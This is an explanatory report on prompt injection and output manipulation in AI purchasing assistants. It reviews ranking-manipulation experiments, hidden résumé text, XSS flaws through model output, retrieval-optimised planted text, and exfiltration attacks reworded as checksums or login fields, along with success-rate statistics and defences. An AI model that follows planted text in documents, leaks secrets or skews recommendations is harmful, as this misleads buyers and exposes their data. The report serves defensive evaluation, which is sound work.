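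In one version, all ten applicants had five years of experience. In another, half had five years and half had ten. The table shows the average number of places gained.

| Model | Added sentence | Gain among equal applicants | Gain for less experienced applicants in the mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Praise | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Order | 4.1 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Praise | 0.6 | 0.0 |
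| GPT-4o-mini | Order | 2.4 | 2.6 |

If ten equal applicants start in random order, the average starting place is 5.5, so an applicant can gain at most 4.5 places on average. With DeepSeek, one sentence of praise moved an applicant up by nearly that much. The gain of 6.5 places is worse because a less experienced applicant has only four equals to overtake, so the rest of the gain must have come from passing people with twice the experience.

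The advantage shrank as more applicants added the sentence, and with DeepSeek it almost vanished when about eight in ten did. Baxi and colleagues conclude that such screening is most vulnerable when candidates are similar and cheating is rare. Three bids for a standard steel bracket, one of them manipulated, fit that description well. The experiment used one job, short résumés and two models that are no longer the strongest available, so its mechanism is more applicable to purchasing than its exact numbers are.

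### Ranking real businesses

In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) tested a setup closer to the supplier assistant, with newer models and real web pages. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 for the best restaurants, hotels or tour operators in a city and saved the pages the models retrieved. They then chose a business that was missing from the answer, or in one case ranked third, and edited one page that mentioned it. The models answered again from the same pages in the same order, so only the edit could explain a consistent change.

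A second model wrote the edits. It received each new answer and could revise its text up to 20 times, using one of 23 techniques per trial. The chosen business came first in 62 of 124 trials, compared with none of 160 runs with the unedited pages. When the researchers repeated the successful edits in fresh sessions, the business came first again 94 percent of the time with Haiku and 58 percent with Sonnet.

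The overall success rate of one half slightly overstates how well the attack works, because 32 of the trials used techniques selected for having worked before. In the 92 trials that covered every technique, the rate was 43 percent. Repeated attempts also made success more likely. In the full set of 46 trials against Sonnet 5, none succeeded on the first attempt and 12 had succeeded by the twentieth.

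*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) reports a more reassuring result for strong models. In this simulated market, agents bought meals and hired contractors for customers, and some businesses added fake awards, invented reviews or planted instructions to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the business with the planted instructions. But these texts were fixed in advance, and the 12 successes against the newer Sonnet 5 suggest that resistance to a fixed text does not reliably predict resistance to an attacker who can keep trying.

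A bracket supplier can't see how the manufacturer's assistant responds, but it may be able to buy the same product or rent the same model, then test its own PDF and revise the edit until it works. Caville and colleagues tested only what happens after the model receives the page, so their figures leave out the difficulty of getting a page retrieved. The supplier doesn't face that difficulty because the purchaser asks the assistant to read every bid.

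### Claims that contain no instruction

The most effective edits in the SIREN experiment were plain statements. When the researchers inserted visible text presenting the business as a top choice, the business ranked first in 10 of 12 trials. Visible instructions telling the model how to rank succeeded in 2 of 12.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting software company, and flagged hidden text in 2,030 of them, about 1 percent. In more than 90 percent of these, applicants had hidden lists of skills, invented experience or wording from the job advertisement, rather than instructions. Some applicants hid text in 2019, before LLM screening was common, presumably to fool keyword searches.

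The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025) gives a much higher figure from the staffing firm ManpowerGroup, which detects hidden text in roughly 10 percent of the résumés it scans with AI. The firms may be counting different things. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues discarded hidden text that looked like a harmless leftover from a template or file conversion, but their manual checks suggest that about one flag in seven was still wrong.

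The counts also don't show that hiding text gets anyone a job. For ethical reasons, the researchers chose not to test this (Kingery, 2026, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*).

*ResumeShield* (2026) cites a likely reason why false facts can work better than instructions. Many screening systems sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education before scoring them. An invented skill fits into the skills field, but an instruction doesn't belong in any field. The supplier assistant would behave similarly if it extracted price, delivery time and certificates from each bid.

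A false claim that contains no instruction is output manipulation but not prompt injection, so a vendor's injection tests may not cover it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tried three general injection detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. PromptGuard caught 5 of the 100 and PromptArmor caught 7. DataSentinel caught 87, but only by flagging nearly every résumé. A hidden list of skills reads just like a visible one, so a detector that receives only the text has little basis for telling them apart.

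The researchers' detector also examines the page. It flags text that is tiny or nearly the same colour as its background, and an LLM then judges whether someone hid it on purpose. It does not address false claims in visible text. Checking a résumé takes under two seconds and costs about a hundredth of a cent, so a vendor can hardly object to the cost of a similar check on PDF bids.

### Telling manipulation from ordinary error

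LLMs also make bad recommendations when nobody is attacking them. In the *Magentic Marketplace* experiments, agents accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 percent of the time, even though the competing businesses were identical. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a study in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. A supplier may legitimately benefit in the same way by hiring a good bid writer.

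An attack can produce the same wrong answer as an ordinary error, but the attacker chooses that answer. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore weak evidence of resistance to manipulation. An assistant that picks the right supplier in 97 of 100 ordinary comparisons may still fail every time one particular bidder wants it to. An attacker can also exploit ordinary errors, for example by submitting its offer first if the assistant tends to favor the first one it receives.

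Asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer can reduce random errors, but it works badly against planted text, which is in the context every time. A better check is to replace the suspicious bid with a plain version that has the same price, delivery date and specifications, and run the comparison several times with each version. If the recommendation is always the same with the original bid but repeatedly different with the plain version, the wording was responsible.

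That still doesn't prove intent. One of the researchers told Kingery that some applicants may have used a résumé template without knowing it contained hidden text. The manufacturer should ask a supplier for an explanation before accusing it of fraud.

### What citations and human checks catch

If the assistant links each statement to its source, a purchaser can see that "market leader in brackets" comes from the bidder's own PDF. This helps most with claims the bidder has an interest in making. But a citation shows only that the source contains the claim. Caville and colleagues kept citations switched on throughout, and the attack still worked. In six of their eight set-ups, the edited page was an independent blog or guide, which a reader would probably trust more than the business's own site. In EchoLeak, the attackers' wording kept the malicious email out of Copilot's list of sources.

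A purchaser can catch other problems, such as the false $4.10 price for a $5.60 bracket, by opening the original document. But with the altered font that Li and colleagues used, the purchaser would see a copyright notice and find nothing wrong. To detect the manipulation, the purchaser would have to compare the visible page with the text the software extracted, and few purchasers can do that without help from the product.

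People also tend to check only what the assistant shows them. A purchaser who verifies the top three of forty bids will not learn that a planted claim pushed the best one down to fourth. Someone can read every bid when there are only three, but with forty, the manufacturer could have ordinary software sort them by price and delivery time and have a person look at any large disagreement with the assistant's ranking. Baxi and colleagues recommend extra scrutiny near the cut-off, where a small change in ranking can alter who gets through.

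### Output that runs as code

Improper output handling is when a program uses a model's output without checking it, and the damage can happen before anyone reads it. The flaw has fallen in OWASP's ranking, but new cases keep appearing.

Unsafe model output usually does its damage in the browser. A web page is text mixed with commands, which are marked by angle brackets. If a chat window inserts model output directly into the page, the browser treats any commands in it as part of the page. A script in the output then runs with the reader's login and can do whatever that reader can do on the site. Security teams call this cross-site scripting, or XSS.

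AnythingLLM, an application for chatting about a collection of documents, had such a flaw until version 1.12.1. According to *CVE-2026-41318*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, when AnythingLLM displayed an image, it placed the image's text description between quotation marks in the page without making it safe first. As in SQL injection, an extra quotation mark could turn the rest of the description into code.

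As a second safeguard, the developers used a library called DOMPurify to remove dangerous code before display nearly everywhere in the application. The model writes the chart captions, but the component that showed them skipped this step. An attacker could therefore plant an instruction in a shared document and wait until a colleague's request produced a chart with a malicious caption.

OSV's *CVE-2026-41318* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, rates the problem 5.4 out of 10, partly because the attacker needs an account and the attack is complicated to carry out. The entry establishes that the path existed in a released product. It also shows why a vendor's statement that it "sanitises model output" isn't enough, since AnythingLLM did so in every part of its chat display except one.

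A customer can attack staff in the same way. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) reports that a single prompt to Lena, the chatbot on Lenovo's website, could make it produce code that steals session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in. The prompt was about 400 characters long and began with an ordinary question about a laptop, according to ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo’s customer service AI chatbot*.

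Web developers have known how to prevent XSS for decades, yet they forget to do so with model output. Escape, a security company, plausibly suggests that this is because the output reaches the browser from the developers' own server, in response to a request from their own page, and so looks like their own content. Developers have learned to distrust what users type, but they can easily overlook that a stranger's document may have determined what the model wrote.

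### Encoding, and what it leaves open

Output encoding replaces characters that have a special meaning to the browser with codes that it only displays. For example, an opening angle bracket becomes `&lt;`, so the reader sees the bracket and the browser runs nothing. The program has to choose the encoding based on where the text will go, because text that is safe in a paragraph may not be safe inside a web address or a script.

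Encoding everything would also remove the headings, tables and links that make answers readable. Most chat products therefore allow some formatting and use a library to remove the rest, which they must do in every component. The permitted formatting can still include images and links, which attackers have used to send data out. Even correct encoding doesn't prevent a page from displaying a false recommendation.

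### Database queries written by a model

Suppose the purchaser asks the supplier assistant what the company paid for brackets last year. In a cautious design, the model provides only a supplier's name and a date, and the program inserts them into a parameterised query that a developer wrote in advance. A planted instruction could still make the assistant look up the wrong supplier, but it couldn't change the query itself.

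Some products let the model write the whole SQL command so that customers can ask questions no developer anticipated. Parameterised queries offer little protection here, because the attacker influences the command itself and a request for the salary table would be valid SQL.

The protection then has to come from the database account. If the assistant's account can only read, and only from the tables of bids and orders, a malicious command can't delete records or reach salaries. The command can still read every price in those tables, so the account should have no more access than the person asking. A vendor can show a reviewer the account's permissions on one page.

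The same reasoning applies to other programs that receive model output. Quarkslab's *From prompt to pwned* notes that the consequences range from XSS to running an attacker's code on the server, depending on which program uses the output without checking it. Having the model pick an operation from a short list is safer than having it write a command for the server to run.

### Fixed formats and approval

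A fixed format limits what the model can pass to the next program. The supplier assistant might have to return a supplier number from the manufacturer's register, a numeric price and a delivery date, and ordinary code would reject anything else. This check would keep a script out of the date field but wouldn't catch a false price. If the format includes a free-text field such as "comments", that field can still contain a script, so the comments need encoding like any other text.

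Approval is the last barrier before actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an order. It works if the approver sees what the program will do. If the screen shows the model's description of an email ("confirms the delivery date with the supplier"), planted text may have shaped that description too. The program should instead display the recipient and full message from the data it is about to send.

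Attackers can target the approval screen. GCVE's *CVE-2026-27740* records a flaw in software that used an LLM to sort flagged posts for human moderators. The software displayed the model's output in the review queue without adequately cleaning it. Someone could write a post that made the model produce a script, which would run when a moderator or administrator opened the queue. The developers released corrected versions and told customers who couldn't update to switch off the AI sorting. When auditors check output validation under AIS-10, they should include staff-only pages, because the people who open them usually have the most powerful accounts.

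## Controlled tests: how often attacks succeed and defences hold

Unlike case reports, controlled tests can give a rate, because researchers make every attempt themselves and count the successes. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal. Buyers can't reliably rank products by comparing rates from different tests, because researchers count different things in each. The same model can score 0.2 percent in one test and 8 percent in another without error in either.

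### How a test is built

A test of the supplier assistant would start with a legitimate task, such as summarising a bid for brackets. The testers would plant an instruction in the bid's PDF to do something specific enough to check, such as emailing last year's prices to an outside address. Ordinary code can then search the assistant's tool calls for that address and those prices. The testers also need to count how many legitimate tasks the assistant completes, because an assistant that refused to open any PDF would resist every attack planted in one but couldn't summarise the bid.

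AgentDojo, an early benchmark from 2024, works this way. Researchers still use it to compare defences such as CaMeL, but fixed benchmarks become outdated quickly, and a near-perfect score on an old one may show only that old attacks have stopped working. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops two older injection tests because recent models resist nearly all the attacks in them. (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards.)

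Good tests also include a run without the attack. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, gave an agent a web page to summarise and an invented secret that it was allowed to send to only one trusted server. The agent's tools were fakes that recorded what it tried to send, so nothing could leave the machine. Each trial used a clean page and a poisoned page, and counted as a successful attack only if the agent kept the secret with the clean page and leaked it with the poisoned one.

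The clean run matters because agents also disclose data when nobody is attacking them. OpenAI made workplace tasks deliberately confusing by using ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-6 Astra, with its standard instructions on when to ask the user for approval, disclosed data it shouldn't have in 4.5 percent of cases on these tasks.

The attacker's goal also affects how often attacks succeed. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goals that need an extra tool from goals that only change how the assistant uses a tool it already needs. If the purchaser asks for a summary and the assistant sends an email, the email itself is suspicious. If the purchaser asks for an email to the winning bidder and the planted text changes the address, the assistant calls only the tools it should. The paper describes the second kind as generally harder to stop, since taking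 tools away doesn't help. A test made up mostly of extra-tool goals will therefore make a defence that restricts tools look more effective than it is.

### Whether the search finds the planted text

Many tests skip retrieval, a step that can defeat the attack. They put the hostile text straight into the model's context, or have the user ask about "the latest email" when the latest email is the attacker's. When the supplier assistant searches thousands of internal files, the model receives the planted text only if it ranks near the top of the results.

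Most such searches use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. The search compares the question's vector u with each document's vector v by their cosine similarity:

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. The application passes the few highest-scoring documents to the model. An instruction to send files to a stranger has little in common with a question about travel expenses, so it ranks below the many documents about travel expenses.

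In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (January 2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues measured how much this protects. When they planted hostile text in 11 standard document collections and searched them with ordinary questions, the searches never returned it. They then added a short opening to the text, designed only to make the search return it. An automatic procedure tried many openings and kept the ones that raised the similarity score. With as few as ten extra tokens, the searches returned the text nearly every time, across eight embedding models and all 11 collections, one of which holds 8.8 million documents. The attack cost as little as $0.21 per targeted question.

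In a test of the whole attack from start to finish, a user asked a group of cooperating agents to summarise emails on a common subject. The mailbox contained one planted email among many genuine ones. In about 80 percent of trials, GPT-4o sent out the user's SSH keys, which are files that give access to servers.

The attacker must anticipate the question and be able to query the right embedding model. Neither is very difficult, since employees ask many predictable questions and a few companies supply many of the embedding models. The long email in EchoLeak needed no such optimisation. Ordinary search therefore protects a company against careless attackers, but probably not against anyone willing to spend a few dollars.

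The chance of a leak from one question is a product of three others:

P(leak) = P(search returns the text) × P(model follows it) × P(data can get out)

Each factor after the first is the probability that a step succeeds if the earlier ones did. Most tests measure only the middle factor. Suppose the search returns planted text for one relevant question in five, the model follows that text 10 percent of the time, and a way to send the data out is always available. The leak rate is then 2 percent per relevant question. For bids, the first factor is 1 because the assistant reads them all. A vendor's low leak rate that includes the search step could therefore be accurate for internal files but far too low for an uploaded PDF.

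### Rewording an attack that failed

Rahman and Kim's August 2026 results show how much the middle factor depends on wording. They tried ten overt kinds of attack on GPT-4o, 20 times each. These included direct orders, hidden web text, encoded text and false claims of urgency. None of the 200 trials succeeded, but that result alone would overstate the model's resistance.

They then kept the same goal but changed how the page described it. The new pages presented the secret as a routine part of a technical request, such as a required field or a checksum, or used a destination whose name resembled the trusted server's. None of them asked the agent to disclose a secret.

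| How the page presented the leak | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Ten overt kinds of attack, combined | 0% | 10% |
| A required login field | 0% | 85% |
| A configuration value | 100% | 0% |
| A checksum | 100% | 100% |
| A server name resembling the trusted one | 70% | 100% |
| All eight versions of the routing attack, combined | 40% | 62.5% |

The models failed on different wordings, so a list of attacks that defeat one model is a poor test of another. Deleting the rule about keeping the secret raised GPT-4o's leak rate only from 32 to 38 percent. Chance could produce that difference, since two runs of an identical set-up gave 32 and 40 percent. So the model probably treated the leak as part of its task and didn't link it to the rule; it is less likely that the attack overrode the rule.

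Rahman and Kim also rewrote the checksum version five times. The rewrites' success rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent and averaged 52 percent. An attacker who tried three of them would have had a 96 percent chance of succeeding at least once. That estimate is uncertain because it rests on five texts with ten trials each, all written by people who already had a working template. When Rahman and Kim wrote 13 new pages around new ideas, none succeeded in 130 trials. Finding a good template seems to be the hard part. Reusing one takes little effort, which is bad for defenders because a template can spread as soon as someone publishes it.

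GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other models tested were small, so the percentages are weak evidence about a product built on a current model. But EchoLeak had already made clear the danger of testing only with well-known attack phrases, and that danger doesn't depend on the model.

### How much a zero proves

Suppose a vendor reports no successes in 300 attempts on the supplier assistant. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

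(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The result is therefore still consistent with a success rate of up to about 1 percent. Statisticians call this a 95 percent upper bound, and dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation. Rahman and Kim made 20 attempts for each kind of attack, so if none succeeded, the exact formula gives an upper bound of about 14 percent.

The calculation assumes that each attempt is drawn independently from the attacks the product will face. Tests usually don't meet this assumption. A vendor that runs 30 planted texts ten times each has made 300 attempts, but if each text nearly always works or nearly always fails, the evidence is closer to that from 30 independent attempts, and the bound is then about 10 percent. The bound also applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. GPT-4o's 0 out of 200 gave an upper bound of about 2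 percent, which was correct for overt attacks but didn't apply to the checksum.

### Repeated attempts in the system cards

An attacker rarely has to stop after one try. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

If each malicious email has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. The better system cards therefore report how many attempts the attacker had.

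The system card that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 shows how widely attack success rates can vary for one model. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment failed without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

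The simple formula overestimates how often repeated attacks succeed here. With a 17.8 percent chance each time, independent attempts would reach 95 percent after 15 tries and almost 100 percent after 200. The measured figure reached only 78.6 percent, presumably because some scenarios resisted everything the attacker tried. An average success rate can hide such differences. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance in half of all scenarios and no chance in the other half, the average is 1 percent, but 100 attempts on one scenario succeed only 43 percent of the time on average, instead of the 63 percent the formula predicts from that average.

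The formula can also understate the risk, because an attacker who learns from failures does better with repeated tries, as in the SIREN experiment on Claude Sonnet 5. A test that reports results for both the first attempt and later ones is far more useful than a single rate and a formula.

By June 2026 the coding figures came from stronger attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports results for attacks that adapt to the target. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's summary of the card, gives a success rate in coding of 0.41 percent, compared with 2.09 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. Quoted alone, the 0.41 percent figure is ambiguous, because it could be a percentage of scenarios or of attempts. If attacks succeeded in 0.41 percent of scenarios within 200 attempts, the model is very resistant. If 0.41 percent of attempts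 succeeded, and attempts are independent, at least one of 200 would succeed 56 percent of the time.

OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model resisted 99.79 percent of indirect attacks and 99.99 percent of direct ones in an internal test. The attacks came from GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find successful attacks. The card also reports an outside test by Gray Swan, a company that develops automated attack tools, which used 1,810 selected attacks on coding, computer use and other tools. With safeguards on, at least one attack succeeded within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5 percent of scenarios, compared with 27.0 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

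Whether safeguards were on can matter as much as which model was tested. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise describes the model's training separately from the safeguards that operate while it runs. A vendor that rents a model gets the results of the training but may not get every filter the developer uses in its own products.

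### An outside test on office work

Developers' tests often use short tasks, but PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* adds attacks to long professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The tasks come from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and the attacks are based on ones PromptArmor's researchers found in real products. The attackers' goals include stealing data, installing ransomware and changing systems without permission.

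| Model | Attack success rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

These are seven of the 22 models in the ranking. The margins of error are too wide to establish an order between neighbours such as Carbon and Argon, or Astra and Fable 5.2. The difference between Carbon and Fable 5.2 is harder to attribute to chance, and the difference between the two versions of Grok is very large. A vendor that says its product "runs on Grok" without giving the version number has therefore omitted the most important detail.

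PromptArmor sells services for assessing the risk of AI vendors, so alarming results help its business. It also set out to build a benchmark that beats leading models, and presents its success rates against them as a selling point. These are reasons to distrust the absolute success rates, since attacks chosen because they work will succeed more often than a typical attacker's would. There is less reason to distrust the ranking of models, because every model faced the benchmark at the same effort setting, but attacks developed against one model may suit that model's weaknesses better than another's.

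### Why the rates don't compare

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra have both undergone three of these tests. The internal figure for Sol comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

| Test | What the rate counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal test | Indirect attacks by GPT-Red that succeed | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan | Scenarios with a success within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
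| FrontierBreach | Attacks on professional tasks that succeed | 33.3% | 7.6% |

Astra ranked as safer than Sol in all three tests, which is good evidence that it is. Nearly all the other results differ between the tests. Astra's failure rate is 0.21 percent or 8.5 percent depending on the test, and the improvement over Sol is about eighteenfold, threefold or fourfold.

The largest improvement is in OpenAI's own test, probably because OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker of the GPT-Red type and then measured it with GPT-Red's evaluations. A model usually improves most on attacks that resemble those it was trained on. Astra's gain against Gray Swan's attacks is smaller but more informative for a buyer, because real attackers also come from outside OpenAI.

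The attacker's skill can change a result more than the choice of model does. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack against the older GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of one set of scenarios, while human testers found one in 13 percent. If one vendor had used GPT-Red and another had hired the human testers, the first would have reported an attack success rate more than six times as high for the same model. Tests also differ in the number of attempts, the attacker's goals, the tools available and whether safeguards are on, and any of these can affect the rate.

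A buyer can therefore compare two models' rates only when they come from the same test. The rates also don't predict how likely a breach is in real use, as TechRepublic notes of OpenAI's percentages. That likelihood depends partly on how many people attack the product, which no laboratory test measures.

### Filters and false alarms

Many vendors put a filter in front of the model to detect planted text. Rahman and Kim found that a separate detector flagged all of their reworded attacks and no clean pages, although the agent itself had followed many of the same texts. A model may detect injections more reliably when it has no other task. Other filters do worse. He et al. give an example of planted text that got past the PromptArmor defence because it was written as an office procedure, with no suspicious phrases.

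Even a very good filter can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company processes a million documents a year, ten of which contain attacks. The filter catches 95 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of clean documents.

| | With an attack | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged | 9 or 10 | About 1,000 |
| Let through | 0 or 1 | About 999,000 |

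Staff would receive about 1,000 false alarms and 9 or 10 real ones, so roughly one alarm in 106 would be real. Checking them at two minutes each would take a manageable 34 hours or so a year. The greater danger is that staff would start dismissing alarms without checking them after the first hundred false ones. If the filter wrongly flagged 1 percent of clean documents, it would raise 10,000 false alarms, and many companies would switch it off.

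The calculation assumes that the filter performs as well on the company's documents as it did in the test, and that attackers don't adjust to it. The figure of ten attacks is invented. If there were more attacks, a larger share of the alarms would be real. A smaller company would get fewer attacks and fewer alarms. A manufacturer that receives 5,000 supplier documents a year would get about five false alarms, which the purchasing department could easily handle.

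Vendors often state the share of attacks caught and leave out the false-alarm rate, but a buyer needs both. By the same rule as before, showing that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1 percent requires testing about 3,000 clean documents without a single false alarm. These documents should resemble the buyer's own, because business documents are full of instructions ("please forward this to accounts") and a filter may flag them far more often than the encyclopedia articles it was tested on.

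Independent testing of these filters is beginning. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026) is a plan for comparing commercial products, with scenarios for direct and indirect injection, stored documents, scripts in model output and database queries. It covers both missed attacks and false alarms. It excludes products that only guard agents' tool calls, so buyers of agents will need other evidence about tool-call security.

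### Training the model to resist

Training can make a model less likely to follow planted text. The progress from Sol to Astra suggests that it helps a good deal, and OpenAI attributes the gain to training against automated attacks. But training can fail to carry over to a new setting. In Rahman and Kim's trials, a tool-using agent trained with SecAlign, a published method, leaked the secret 32.5 percent of the time. They checked separately that the method was working as intended, so a faulty installation is unlikely to explain the leaks.

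Instructions in the system prompt had equally unpredictable effects. A rule against revealing the secret "in any form" reduced GPT-4o's leak rate from 31.9 percent to zero. With a rule that named specific forbidden behaviours but omitted the general phrase, the rate was 48.8 percent. A vendor trying to be thorough could easily write the weaker rule, and no reviewer could tell which rule works by reading them. A vendor that relies on the wording of its system prompt should therefore repeat its injection test whenever it edits that prompt.

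### Checking the action

Another approach is to ignore how the text is worded and check what the agent is about to do. AttriGuard asks whether the agent would take the same action without the outside text's influence. In the supplier assistant it would work roughly as follows:

1. The purchaser asks for a summary of a bid. After reading the PDF, the assistant proposes to email the price history to an outside address.
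2. AttriGuard holds the email and repeats that step, with the earlier conversation unchanged but the PDF rewritten so that its facts remain and its commands are weaker.
3. If the assistant proposes essentially the same action again, the purchaser's request was probably the reason for it, and AttriGuard lets it through.
4. If the email disappears or changes substantially, the PDF was probably the reason, and AttriGuard blocks it.

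The comparison has to be approximate, because a model may word the same email differently each time. In tests with four models and two benchmarks, including AgentDojo, He and colleagues report that no fixed attack succeeded. The agent lost about 3 percent of its normal usefulness and used about twice as many tokens. CaMeL, which plans before reading, also stopped every attack, but it lost about 20 percent of its usefulness and used five times as many tokens.

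Fixed attacks are an easy test for any defence, because the attacker wrote them without knowing what the defence does. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues) tested published defences against attackers who knew the defence and could adapt to it. Most of the defences failed, including many that had reported attack success rates near zero. This is probably the most important result for anyone reading a vendor's test report, because a low rate against fixed attacks is weak evidence of a low rate against a determined attacker.

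He and colleagues adapted that method and gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence and of the user's task. The success rate against AttriGuard rose from zero to 6.6 percent on Gemini 2.5, compared with between 29.5 and 82.0 percent against the other leading defences. The attacker knew more than a real one normally would, so these rates are closer to a worst case than to a forecast. But He and colleagues were testing their own defence, and someone with more to gain from breaking it might find better attacks. They acknowledge that they have no proof that it is secure.

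AttriGuard also leaves out some attacks on purpose. It only examines tool calls, so it can't stop planted text from steering a written answer, such as a recommendation of one bid over another. It doesn't cover tasks in which the user lets a document determine the assistant's actions. If the purchaser tells the assistant to carry out the steps in a supplier's file, the supplier can add a step.

The simplest check on an action is a list of permitted destinations. In Rahman and Kim's test, such a list stopped every leak because the agent could not send anything elsewhere. Separating the model that reads from the model that acts also reduced leaks to zero, and the agent still completed 90 percent of its ordinary tasks. Rewording an attack doesn't defeat either measure, because neither depends on recognising attacks.

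But the agent's tools in that test were fakes that sent nothing. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the permitted sites passed the stolen data on to the attacker. A test with fake tools can't reveal that weakness, so a score of zero for a list of permitted destinations doesn't show whether the sites on the list would pass data on.

### From the model's score to the product's

A system card describes a model, but the product a buyer gets can behave differently. Rahman and Kim tried their attacks on both ChatGPT and the model that developers can pay to use. The developer model leaked up to 100 percent of the time. ChatGPT didn't leak in any of 48 valid trials, though with so few trials its true leak rate could still be about 6 percent. Something in the product made the difference, but Rahman and Kim couldn't see inside it and didn't guess what it was.

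A vendor can also take a model with an excellent score and give it administrator access to every file, an unrestricted email tool and a chat window that loads images from anywhere. The model's score wouldn't change, but each successful attack would do far more damage. Zhang and colleagues argue that success against a few chosen models is an unstable basis for calling a system vulnerable, so they looked for open paths into the context instead. Of the tools they examined, 132 (92.3 percent) passed outside data on without cleaning it. Finding an open path doesn't measure how often attacks succeed, but the path will still be there after the vendor changes models.

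Another gap for a purchasing department is that neither test lists winning a contract among the attacker's goals. Gray Swan's scenarios cover stolen or destroyed data, compromised systems and unauthorised payments, and FrontierBreach's listed goals are similar. The model with the best score in both tests might still recommend whichever bidder for the bracket contract praises itself most skilfully.

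With the vendor's permission, the manufacturer can gather some evidence itself during a trial period. It could take 100 old sets of bids, add a different misleading sentence to one losing bid in each, and count how often the recommendation changes. Repeating the comparisons with the unaltered bids would show how often it changes without an added sentence. If the altered bids never win, the true success rate for sentences of that kind is probably below 3 percent. The head of purchasing then has to decide whether 3 percent is acceptable given the size of the contract, and whether a person should read the bids for larger contracts.

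## Field evidence: attacks and incidents recorded in real use

Whether 3 percent is acceptable also depends on how many suppliers will try, and field records offer some evidence of that. Public databases collect reported flaws and incidents, and several research teams have searched live websites and email for planted instructions. These sources record many flaws and attempts, but very few cases in which a company demonstrably lost something.

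### The OWASP ranking of 2026

OWASP based its earlier rankings of LLM risks on practitioners' judgement. For the edition of August 3, 2026, it also checked that judgement against records of what had gone wrong. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. It then built classifiers to read them and identified 6,639 with enough detail to sort. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article from Invicti, which sells application security tools, votes make up three-quarters of the ranking and incidents one-quarter.

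Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. The weights don't fully explain how it stayed first. Suppose OWASP had simply averaged the places. If prompt injection was eleventh on incidents, the best place outside the top ten, its average would be:

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

Sensitive information disclosure, second in the final list, seems to have been second on both counts. Its average rank would then be 2, ahead of prompt injection. So OWASP either scored the votes in a way that rewards a large lead or left room for judgement. Invicti's account suggests judgement, because it gives what OWASP calls a "defense effect" as the main reason prompt injection kept first place. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP as saying, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

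Prompt injection's first-place ranking therefore mostly reflects what practitioners believe. Hundreds of people who attack and defend these systems took part, so the ranking has some value as evidence, but it doesn't prove that injection causes the most incidents.

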